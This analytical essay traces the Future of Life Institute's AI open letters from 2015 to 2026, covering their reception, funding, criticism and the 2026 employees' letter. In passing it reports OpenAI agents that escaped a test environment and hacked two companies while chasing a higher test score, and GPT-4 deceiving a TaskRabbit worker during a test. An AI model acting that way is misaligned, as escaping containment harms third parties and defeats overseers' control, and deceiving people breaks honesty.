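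This helps explain why the laboratories ignored the request. It does not explain why so many other people paid attention, unless the most important condition on Belfield's list was that the issue be uncertain and prominent. Belfield expected AI to seem less novel over time, and thought the "window of influence may be shrinking". But Belfield also accepted that technical breakthroughs, such as language models, could keep raising new policy problems. ChatGPT was a much bigger breakthrough of this kind than most people had expected.

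### A public that was already alarmed

Many people were worried about AI before they heard of the letter, which is the main rival explanation for the response. Millions had already tried ChatGPT. Tegmark told Albergotti that three years earlier most experts had thought a machine that could use language well enough to fool a person was decades away, and "then GPT-4 gave us that". If he was right that many people were already anxious and had kept quiet only out of fear, a similar letter from another respectable organisation that week might have received a similar response.

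The organisers' surprise supports this view. Tallinn said the Institute had wanted to see how people would respond, and that "the results were mindblowing", according to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". Organisers often talk this way about a success, but Tallinn and Tegmark had watched thousands of people sign the Institute's earlier letters. They should have been less surprised if those letters had been a good guide to the 2023 response.

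The signature totals seem to weaken the case that ChatGPT explains the response. The pause letter has slightly fewer signatures than the weapons letter, which Russell and Walsh launched long before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the weapons letter had been open for nearly eight years longer. The pause letter also gathered most of its signatures within six weeks, much faster than the weapons letter did. Even so, ChatGPT did not bring a tenfold increase in signers.

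Everyone else's reaction had changed. Tegmark pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the dangers. People "from far outside of AI" had started to give their opinions. Signatures are a poor measure of this change, since a senator can call a hearing without signing anything. The pause letter was an ordinary success as a petition but got extraordinary news coverage, which the alarm about new language models explains better than the earlier letters do.

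### Money

The Institute had also become much richer. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, roughly 95 times what the Institute had awarded to its 37 research teams in 2015. The price of Shiba Inu was extremely volatile, so that figure is a poor guide to what the Institute could spend. It used some of the money for a $25 million grants programme and for AI safety fellowships named after Buterin.

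The Institute had replaced its volunteers of 2015 with paid staff, who wrote the pause letter. By 2026 it had more than 35 full-time employees and called itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. It presumably had fewer in 2023, but enough to draft the letter, collect names, answer the press, publish a long set of answers within three days and issue detailed policy recommendations two weeks later. Volunteers with other jobs would have struggled to do all of this so quickly.

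Money is therefore a serious alternative to old friendships as an explanation for how fast the Institute moved. It explains the public response less well, because the volunteers had got the weapons letter into newspapers around the world and collected thousands of signatures almost at once. An open letter costs very little, and Musk's name did more to interest newspaper editors than a communications department would have.

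The letters may have helped to attract Buterin's gift. A donor who wants to reduce existential risk has to have heard of an organisation that works on it, and the letters were what the Institute was best known for. If they did help, part of what the money achieved in 2023 was an indirect effect of the letters.

Money and fame did not always bring the Institute many signatures. In February 2024 it and The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other senior public figures, published an open letter asking world leaders to take a long view of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. By June 2026 the letter had 2,672 signatures, according to the Institute, about a twelfth of the pause letter's total. The Institute was better known by then and had similar resources, though it may not have tried as hard to attract the public. Still, the difference suggests that even an experienced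 organiser cannot always produce a large response, and that people sign when the subject already worries them and the request is specific.

### A newcomer's single sentence

The Center for AI Safety, which researchers had founded in 2022, had no history of open letters when it published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, nevertheless signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. So did people outside AI research, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. Among the large companies, Meta was conspicuously absent.

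The signers said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that in a longer statement the main message could get lost and "people might object to small details". The response to the pause letter had shown that he was right. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance, but he signed the new statement, which had no technical detail, because it did not ask him to pause.

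More of the signatories displayed on the Institute's research-priorities letter signed the extinction statement, organised by the newer Center for AI Safety, than signed the Institute's own pause letter. Their willingness to sign therefore depended more on the wording of the request than on a long relationship with the organiser.

But the extinction statement is an imperfect test of what the Institute would have achieved without its past. It came after the pause letter had made it easier to talk about extinction in public. The Center also had more time, since it published 11 weeks after the release of GPT-4, while the Institute published its letter after about two. And the Center asked for far less. A better test would be a newcomer without old allies that demanded a halt in March 2023, but there is no obvious example.

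### Four times as many names

The Institute borrowed from the Center's approach in 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a conditional ban and, like the Center's 2023 statement, was one sentence long. The short introduction repeats a phrase the Center used in 2023, giving the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to build such systems. In Tilly's terms, this was a small change to a familiar method.

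The Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities behind it, as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. By that evening it had over 15,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000 by the end of the month, and the Institute's list of letters showed 134,015 in June 2026. That is more than four times the pause letter's total. (A copy of the statement's own website from July 2026 shows only 71,390, which is probably an old figure. It includes 5,000 signatures that Ekō, another campaign group, collected for the same petition.)

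The signers were also more varied. They included Prince Harry, the musician Kate Bush, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It also described the statement as building on earlier letters, including the Center's own.

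The larger total may reflect a following that the Institute's letters had built up. By October 2025 its newsletter went to more than 60,000 subscribers, and many people will have remembered the pause letter. But the Institute also had more money and staff than in 2015, far more people used AI, and surveys suggested that most American voters wanted oversight of the companies. Each of the competing explanations predicts a large response in 2025, so the total cannot show which is right.

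The total counts against the idea that a stronger demand always attracts fewer people. A prohibition sounds more drastic than a six-month pause, but it was easy for the public to support because nobody had yet built a superintelligence, so no one had to withdraw a product or stop a training run. The heads of the leading laboratories, who had made superintelligence their goal, still did not sign.

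### A thousand employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They added that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down, and that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

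The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone outside the companies to check that everybody did, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

As with the pause letter, an alarming event had come first. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to get a higher score on a test of their cybersecurity skills, had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach had therefore led, at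 least briefly and at one company, to something close to the pause that the 2023 letter had failed to bring about despite its thousands of signatures.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatures on the employees' letter on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison puts the total a few days later at 1,324. The named signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), the signers were what set the letter apart from earlier open letters, which had mostly come from outside critics.

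It is not clear who organised the letter. Its website presents it as a statement by the employees and names no organiser. There was evidently some kind of team, because a well-known OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon joked that the "PTF people" had preferred the pseudonym to a real name on the list. The Institute does not seem to have been behind the letter, since it listed it only as news in its newsletter and would surely have claimed it if it could.

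If that is right, the employees' letter is the best evidence that a campaign can collect its first thousand names quickly without the Institute's history. But its organisers had a different advantage, because the people they wanted worked in a handful of companies and could reach one another through the mailing lists and chat rooms that Belfield had described. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the list of signers with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small but enough to fill a long list.

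The wording also helped. thezvi thought the drafters had made three good choices in asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing "pace" where others had written "pause", and not spelling out how bad things might get. A researcher unsure about the danger could therefore sign. Nate Soares, who had signed the research-priorities letter and the pause letter, was glad that the statement existed but criticized its "softpedaling". He wanted the employees to say plainly that society might need to stop.

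Under Belfield's theory, the employees' letter looks stronger than the pause letter because its signers had scarce skills that their employers needed, but weaker because they petitioned Washington instead of threatening to withhold those skills. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "It is their company. They could just stop." This is somewhat too simple, because a company that stops alone may lose to the others, and the letter's point was that nobody wanted to go first. But the objection applies much more to the chief executives who signed than to ordinary engineers, and the employees did give up their best means of applying pressure.

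Some employees had used that kind of pressure a few months earlier, in February 2026, when workers at Google and OpenAI asked their managers to join Anthropic in refusing certain military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against one another. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). This is the common-knowledge argument again. The organisers said they had no affiliation with any AI company. By 2026 people inside and outside the industry were using open letters much as the Institute had, whether or not they had learned this from the Institute.

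| Letter | Organiser | Request | Signers at or near launch | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic among the signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | The Institute | Stop training the largest models for at least six months | Over 1,100 | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | About 350 | All three |
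| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | The Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Over 700 | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not named on its website | Develop the means to slow AI development | 1,134 | Anthropic's |

The last two columns show that the heads of the laboratories signed when they did not have to stop anything, and that the organiser's history had little to do with winning them over.

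### The first thousand names and the rest

The first thousand signatures on the pause letter need a different explanation from the attention that followed. The Institute collected most of them while the letter was still under embargo, so news coverage cannot have prompted those. People signed because they were invited and because GPT-4 had made them uneasy enough to agree. Their unease does not explain how the Institute found them, asked them and had their answers within two weeks.

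Old contacts probably account for a good part of the speed of the 2023 response, and paid staff for much of the rest. It is harder to say how much the letters themselves contributed, because the Institute had also met these people through its conferences and grants. Tegmark could have kept in touch with Russell without publishing anything. An earlier signature seems more likely to have led someone like Wozniak to respond, since he was neither an AI researcher nor a grant winner.

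The earlier letters contributed much less to the size of the public response. Reporters rarely mentioned them, officials did not need them, and the organisers had not expected such a reaction. If the Institute had published nothing before March 2023 but had still obtained the same signatures, the coverage would probably have been much the same. The earlier letters mattered mainly because they helped the Institute get some of those signatures, above all Musk's, Wozniak's and Bengio's.

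Publishing early may have mattered more than the number of signatures. Because the Institute published its letter within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, the first big public argument about the new models was over whether to pause them. European parliamentarians responded to that proposal in April 2023, and reporters compared the extinction statement with it in May. In July 2026, when laboratory employees wanted a way to slow down, their supporters were still explaining that the employees were not calling for a pause.

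## Criticism the Institute carried into 2023

Musk's signature helped the pause letter make headlines, and within two days critics were using his signature against the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March 2023, quoted several researchers who objected to the text. Its headline mentioned Musk but not the Institute.

### Musk's money and Musk's company

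Musk had paid for most of the Institute's first grants in 2015. His foundation gave it another $4 million in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), and he was still one of its advisers. Reuters called the Musk Foundation the Institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* called the foundation the Institute's "largest listed donor".

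The summary figures in the Institute's tax filings, which ProPublica collects, do not name donors, but readers can use the filings to estimate how much the Institute depended on Musk's money.

| Period | Contributions to the Institute | Known gifts from Musk or his foundation | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $13.5 million | $10 million, announced in 2015 | Up to 74% |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $4 million | 0.6% |
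| 2022 | $21,898 | None known | Unknown |
| 2014–2022 | $684 million | $14 million | About 2% |

The first share is a maximum, because some of the $10 million may have reached the researchers without passing through the Institute's accounts. Still, no other known donor of those years gave nearly as much. Open Philanthropy, which had added about $1.2 million to the 2015 grants, gave $626,000 in general support from 2017 to 2020.

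After Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, Musk's money hardly mattered to the Institute's finances. Musk cannot have given more than $21,898 in 2022, the year before the letter. But few reporters could have known this in March 2023. In January VICE World News had described Buterin as a donor of $25 million. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), published in Politico a year after the letter, revealed the scale of the Institute's wealth and called it "previously unreported". The Institute had apparently not publicised the amount, so it looked far more dependent on Musk than it was.

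Critics had better grounds for questioning Musk's motives than his money. On 9 March 2023 he registered a company called X.AI in Nevada with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later, and the letter came out about two weeks after that. Reporters found the filing in April, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* described the company as an apparent rival to OpenAI. A new company with no model would have lost nothing in a pause, and it could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips.

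A blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, extended the objection to other signers. It argued that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI, and that many signers worked for companies that could use the time to catch up.

Tegmark told Reuters that the suggestion that Musk was trying to slow down the competition was "quite hilarious". He said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". He was speaking before the X.AI filing came to light, and Musk could have signed the letter for selfish reasons even if others had written it for good ones.

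Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before he had an AI company of his own, so self-interest does not explain his opinions very well. Google's leaders did not sign the letter, though Google had more to gain than anyone from holding OpenAI back. But readers could no longer treat Musk as disinterested, and he was the signatory most of them had heard of. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a misinformation researcher at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda. Campaigners had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought it, and the company's plans to charge for research data had already affected her laboratory.

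The 2015 letters caused this problem by helping to make Musk the Institute's most famous supporter. In 2015 he ran Tesla and SpaceX and funded academics who studied AI safety. By 2023 he also owned Twitter and was founding an AI laboratory, and the Institute could not undo its past association with him.

### The first footnote

The pause letter's opening sentence says that "extensive research" has shown the profound risks of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". The first work cited in that sentence's footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argues that language models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them, and that very large models use a lot of energy and repeat the prejudices in their training data.

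The four answered on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes much of their statement. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies, which were gathering power and making society less equal.

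Part of their argument concerns blame. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, says in its summary that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". If people come to fear a digital mind, they may forget to ask which company released it and who approved the release.

Tegmark replied that the Institute cited people only as "endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This reply fails because the sentence itself was what the critics objected to. Bender and her co-authors listed "human-competitive intelligence", in quotation marks, among the things they considered imaginary. Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cites, objected to the same idea. She had written about how existing AI could make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, and she told Reuters that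 AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. The Institute had cited research on the dangers of present systems as evidence about much more capable ones. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another researcher it cited, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

Researchers had doubted the Institute's priorities since 2015, at first mostly because they thought superintelligence was too far away to worry about. By 2023 critics were also making a moral complaint, that richer and safer people were choosing which dangers counted. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was more concerned about regulators' time. In AI Now's *Elon Musk and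 several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she says that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that several of the letter's supporters and organisers were longtermists, and that critics traced longtermism to the eugenics movement. That is a serious charge against longtermism, but it has little bearing on whether to train a larger model. Someone who doesn't care about the distant future could still support a pause because they think AI might kill people now alive, or put them out of work within ten years.

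In its answers of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute denied that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, weapons, concentrated economic power, and damage to workers and the environment, and thanked the scholars drawing attention to them. It said it had supported the EU's AI law, US standards for managing AI risks, and action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Myers West had also cited the Commission's warning about such claims, so the two sides agreed on some issues despite their dispute.

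The Asilomar Principles were some earlier evidence of the Institute's good faith. Principles 12 and 13 deal with privacy, and principles 14 and 15 call for AI to benefit as many people as possible and for its profits to be shared broadly. But the only principle the Institute quoted in the pause letter was one of the five on longer-term issues. The letter mentions propaganda, lost jobs and threats to democracy, but leaves out some subjects the principles covered, including privacy. It also doesn't mention bias or discrimination, and the principles hadn't named bias either.

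The Institute's leaders reinforced this criticism in interviews. thezvi, who was glad the letter existed, noticed that Tallinn was clearly thinking of existential risk when he explained it on the BBC, and that Tegmark played down the threat to jobs. The critics were therefore largely right about the organisers' main concern, but they may have been less right about the signers. Most of the 37 early signers who answered Struckman and Kupiec were more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe.

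### Warnings as advertising

Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". She and her co-authors feared that such language would persuade people to trust ChatGPT's answers too much. It could also help AI companies sell their products, since a warning that a machine may soon outsmart everyone makes it sound powerful to investors and to managers who buy software.

This accusation would have made little sense in January 2015, when no laboratory had a general-purpose chatbot to sell. But in August 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that "end-of-days hype" surrounded many AI firms. They wanted attention for wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing instead. The Conversation's *Let’s base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* made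 the related point that Silicon Valley's fears led to "major investment not caution", while most large technology firms had cut their responsible-AI teams. By July, Musk had provided an example by launching xAI, partly, he said, to prevent the extinction of mankind (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*).

The Institute answered that AI systems were becoming general and competitive with people at many tasks, and that several laboratories had said they aimed to build machines as capable as the best humans. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon this would happen. For readers who still thought this was hype, it gave three examples of dangers that did not depend on such machines. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons. OpenAI had described how GPT-4, in a test, tricked a worker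 on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. And a man had killed himself after talking with a chatbot. More examples like these in the letter itself would have made it harder to call alarmist.

Critics who called the letter advertising claimed that the capabilities it warned about were imaginary and that the warnings helped sell the products. The first claim has become harder to defend. The Conversation's article said that ChatGPT was "obviously not a path to superintelligence", but by July 2026 employees of the leading companies were writing that they might be close to automating AI research. The second claim could be true even if the warnings were accurate, since an honest description of a powerful product may also attract buyers. Nobody seems to have measured whether the letter attracted any, and ChatGPT had already attracted plenty without it.

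People who wanted AI to flourish also criticised the letter. In July 2023 BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, circulated its own open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'", and more than 1,370 people signed. The signatories called AI "a transformative force for good" and asked for professional standards and strong regulation. BCS said a pause was unrealistic and would have helped bad actors. It evidently thought that frightening the public was bad for its members' field.

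The accusation fits the May 2023 extinction statement better than the pause letter, since heads of AI companies signed the statement without giving anything up. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The pause letter demanded that OpenAI stop training its next model, which less clearly served the company's interests.

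### Another letter without a penalty

Some critics thought the letter would have no effect. The blog post *Don’t be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* predicted that an international agreement would take about ten years and that no government would risk falling behind the others. "Until an actual AI-generated disaster takes place, expect no action," it concluded. It also criticized the signers for listing things that should happen without saying who should do them.

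That complaint applies better to the Asilomar Principles than to the pause letter, which named who should act, first the laboratories and then governments, although it was vaguer about who would write and check the safety protocols. But the Institute still had no way to penalise a company that ignored the letter. Hassabis and Musk had both signed a principle against cutting corners on safety, and both were running or founding competing laboratories by the spring of 2023. Signing it had not slowed them down, so the Institute had little reason to expect them to heed a request to pause.

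The earlier documents gave critics good evidence that letters do not restrain companies, but the critics do not seem to have used it much. The blog post relied on the incentives of companies and governments, which would have been the same if the Institute had never published anything.

thezvi had little patience with people who opposed the letter because six months would achieve little ("Yes, we know"). He thought that people who sign only when someone has settled every detail will never manage to coordinate at all. He saw the pause as practice for later cooperation, and agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that the practice should start even if it is "in some sense 'too early'". This is a good reason to publish a first letter. It is a weaker reason to publish a fourth, because by then the practice ought to have produced some cooperation.

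The Institute has since conceded much of this. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) still wrote of an "out-of-control and unregulated race" in *The Pause Letter*. The blogger's prediction about disasters also looks shrewd. OpenAI briefly paused its training in July 2026 because its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

### A grant in Sweden

In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter of intent to give $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up. VICE World News describes the paper as a fringe far-right outlet that published Holocaust revisionism and advocated ethnopluralism, the racist doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Before the Swedish election that September, one of its editors urged readers to support a violent neo-Nazi group, the Nordic Resistance Movement. Expo, an anti-racist organisation in Stockholm, obtained the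 letter of intent through a public records request and published the story on 13 January 2023, about two and a half months before the pause letter.

The Institute gave its explanation five days later in *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). According to the statement, the application was for a media project related to the Institute's goals. A first check had classified the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and staff noticed that it was one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. The Institute said that the newspaper's website played down its extremism, and that it did not take labels like "extremist" at face value because people now use them so casually. In the autumn, staff looked further, found the newspaper endorsing ethnopluralism and rejected the proposal. The Institute says it told the foundation in November,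 a month before Expo first contacted the Institute, and never paid anything.

If those dates are right, the Institute withdrew because of what it had learned, not because journalists were asking questions. Its account of the letter of intent is less convincing. The Institute says the letter was only the fourth of seven steps in its grant process, with "further due diligence" to follow. But VICE reported that the Institute confirmed the grant in the letter and said it would pay once Nya Dagbladet had registered the foundation. A recipient would have had no reason to expect another investigation.

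Tegmark was also unusually well placed to find out what kind of newspaper Nya Dagbladet was before promising it money. He grew up in Sweden and speaks Swedish. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper, which also linked to Shapiro's podcast. Tegmark had been a guest on the podcast and had recommended it. He denied any nepotism, saying that the newspaper had never paid his brother and that the grant included no money for Shapiro. Nothing in VICE's report contradicts this.

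This affair came from the Institute's growing work as a grant-maker and had nothing to do with the earlier open letters. Musk was not involved either, and Tegmark complained about reporters who stressed the connection to him. VICE nevertheless opened its article by describing the Institute as a non-profit that had received millions of dollars from Musk. Neither Reuters nor Fox Business mentioned Nya Dagbladet in its report on the backlash against the pause letter, so the affair was probably not one of the main arguments against the letter.

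The Institute made a similar mistake in March, when it displayed signatures on the pause letter before checking whether they were real. In the Swedish case, it had promised the money before investigating the recipient. In January it had said it was reviewing its procedures for grants, but it apparently did not apply the lesson about checking first to the letter, its next big project.

### The same complaints about a newcomer

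The reception of the extinction statement helps show which objections came from the Institute's past. The Center for AI Safety had published no earlier letters, and Musk was not among the prominent supporters of its statement. On the day the statement came out, DAIR republished Gebru and her co-authors' March response to the pause letter. A Fortune writer also thought the one-sentence statement shared one of the pause letter's most criticised features, its emphasis on long-term risks over propaganda and bias. The writer was more worried that AI would have an "insidious effect on society", as social media had.

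Critics would therefore probably have complained about outlook and hype no matter who had organised the pause letter. The comparison is imperfect, because the critics had already prepared their arguments against the Institute and only had to reuse them. But it suggests that Musk was the main burden left by the earlier letters. The Institute's other problems in 2023, the grant and the false signatures, came from careless checking.

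### New Orleans without the laboratories

In January 2026 the Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a new set of principles. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers. The Institute published the results on 4 March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

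The heads of the laboratories had been among the guests at Asilomar in 2017, but this time the Institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on the future of AI, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies come to dominate such meetings through their size and money. Aguirre said the declaration reflected a darker situation, in which former colleagues now ran companies that were racing one another and had the US government's support. He said it was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar Principles.

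Several of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeat the Asilomar principles almost word for word, including those on sharing prosperity and on choosing "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI. The Institute also reused its 2025 demand that nobody develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support. But many of the new principles are much more specific. For example, companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

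The declaration addresses some old criticisms. Blue and Hogan had complained that the Asilomar Principles gave people rights only over data "they generate". The new privacy principle covers all personal data, including what a company infers from it. Another principle requires companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly, a requirement Myers West and Bender could both support. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors had accused the Institute of sharing a vision of radically enhanced "posthumans". In the preamble, the Institute now condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity.

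The list of supporters is also very different. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Bengio and Russell signed again. So did Meredith Whittaker, one of the industry critics whose absence from Asilomar Blue and Hogan had noted.

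Gebru and her co-authors would still find gaps in the 33 principles, which do not mention bias, discrimination, damage to the environment or the badly paid workers who label training data. The Institute had called the first three deeply concerning in 2023. Some of these subjects might have divided a group that ranged from Bannon to the Progressive Democrats of America. Every principle had the support of at least 94% of those present, and an organiser who wants that much agreement has to leave out divisive subjects.

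The charge of futility has changed, because no company has agreed to the declaration and so none can break its word. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, hoped legislators would find it harder to ignore unions and churches acting together, and thought the public would have to force the government to act if it did not act on its own. That is a more practical plan than asking laboratories to stop, but such alliances are fragile. Humans First, a separate campaign, united left and right at a meeting in a New York church hall in March. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that exactly a month later the campaign renamed itself a movement of "grassroots conservatives". Joe Allen, who spoke for the right at the New York meeting, had also been in New Orleans.

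The Institute's checks on signatories are still imperfect. It told The Verge, which published Nguyen's article, that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had signed the declaration. The signer was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge printed a correction.

The Institute has tried to remove the old suspicion about its money. It says on its *Finances* page that it takes no donations from large technology companies or from any company trying to build human-level AI, and it names Musk's company as an example. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than it spent on staff. In February 2026 it began an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million.

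Buterin, whose gift made spending on this scale possible, has objected to the Institute's direction. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his view that large political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian results or a worldwide backlash. He attached no conditions to the money and has no role in the Institute's decisions.
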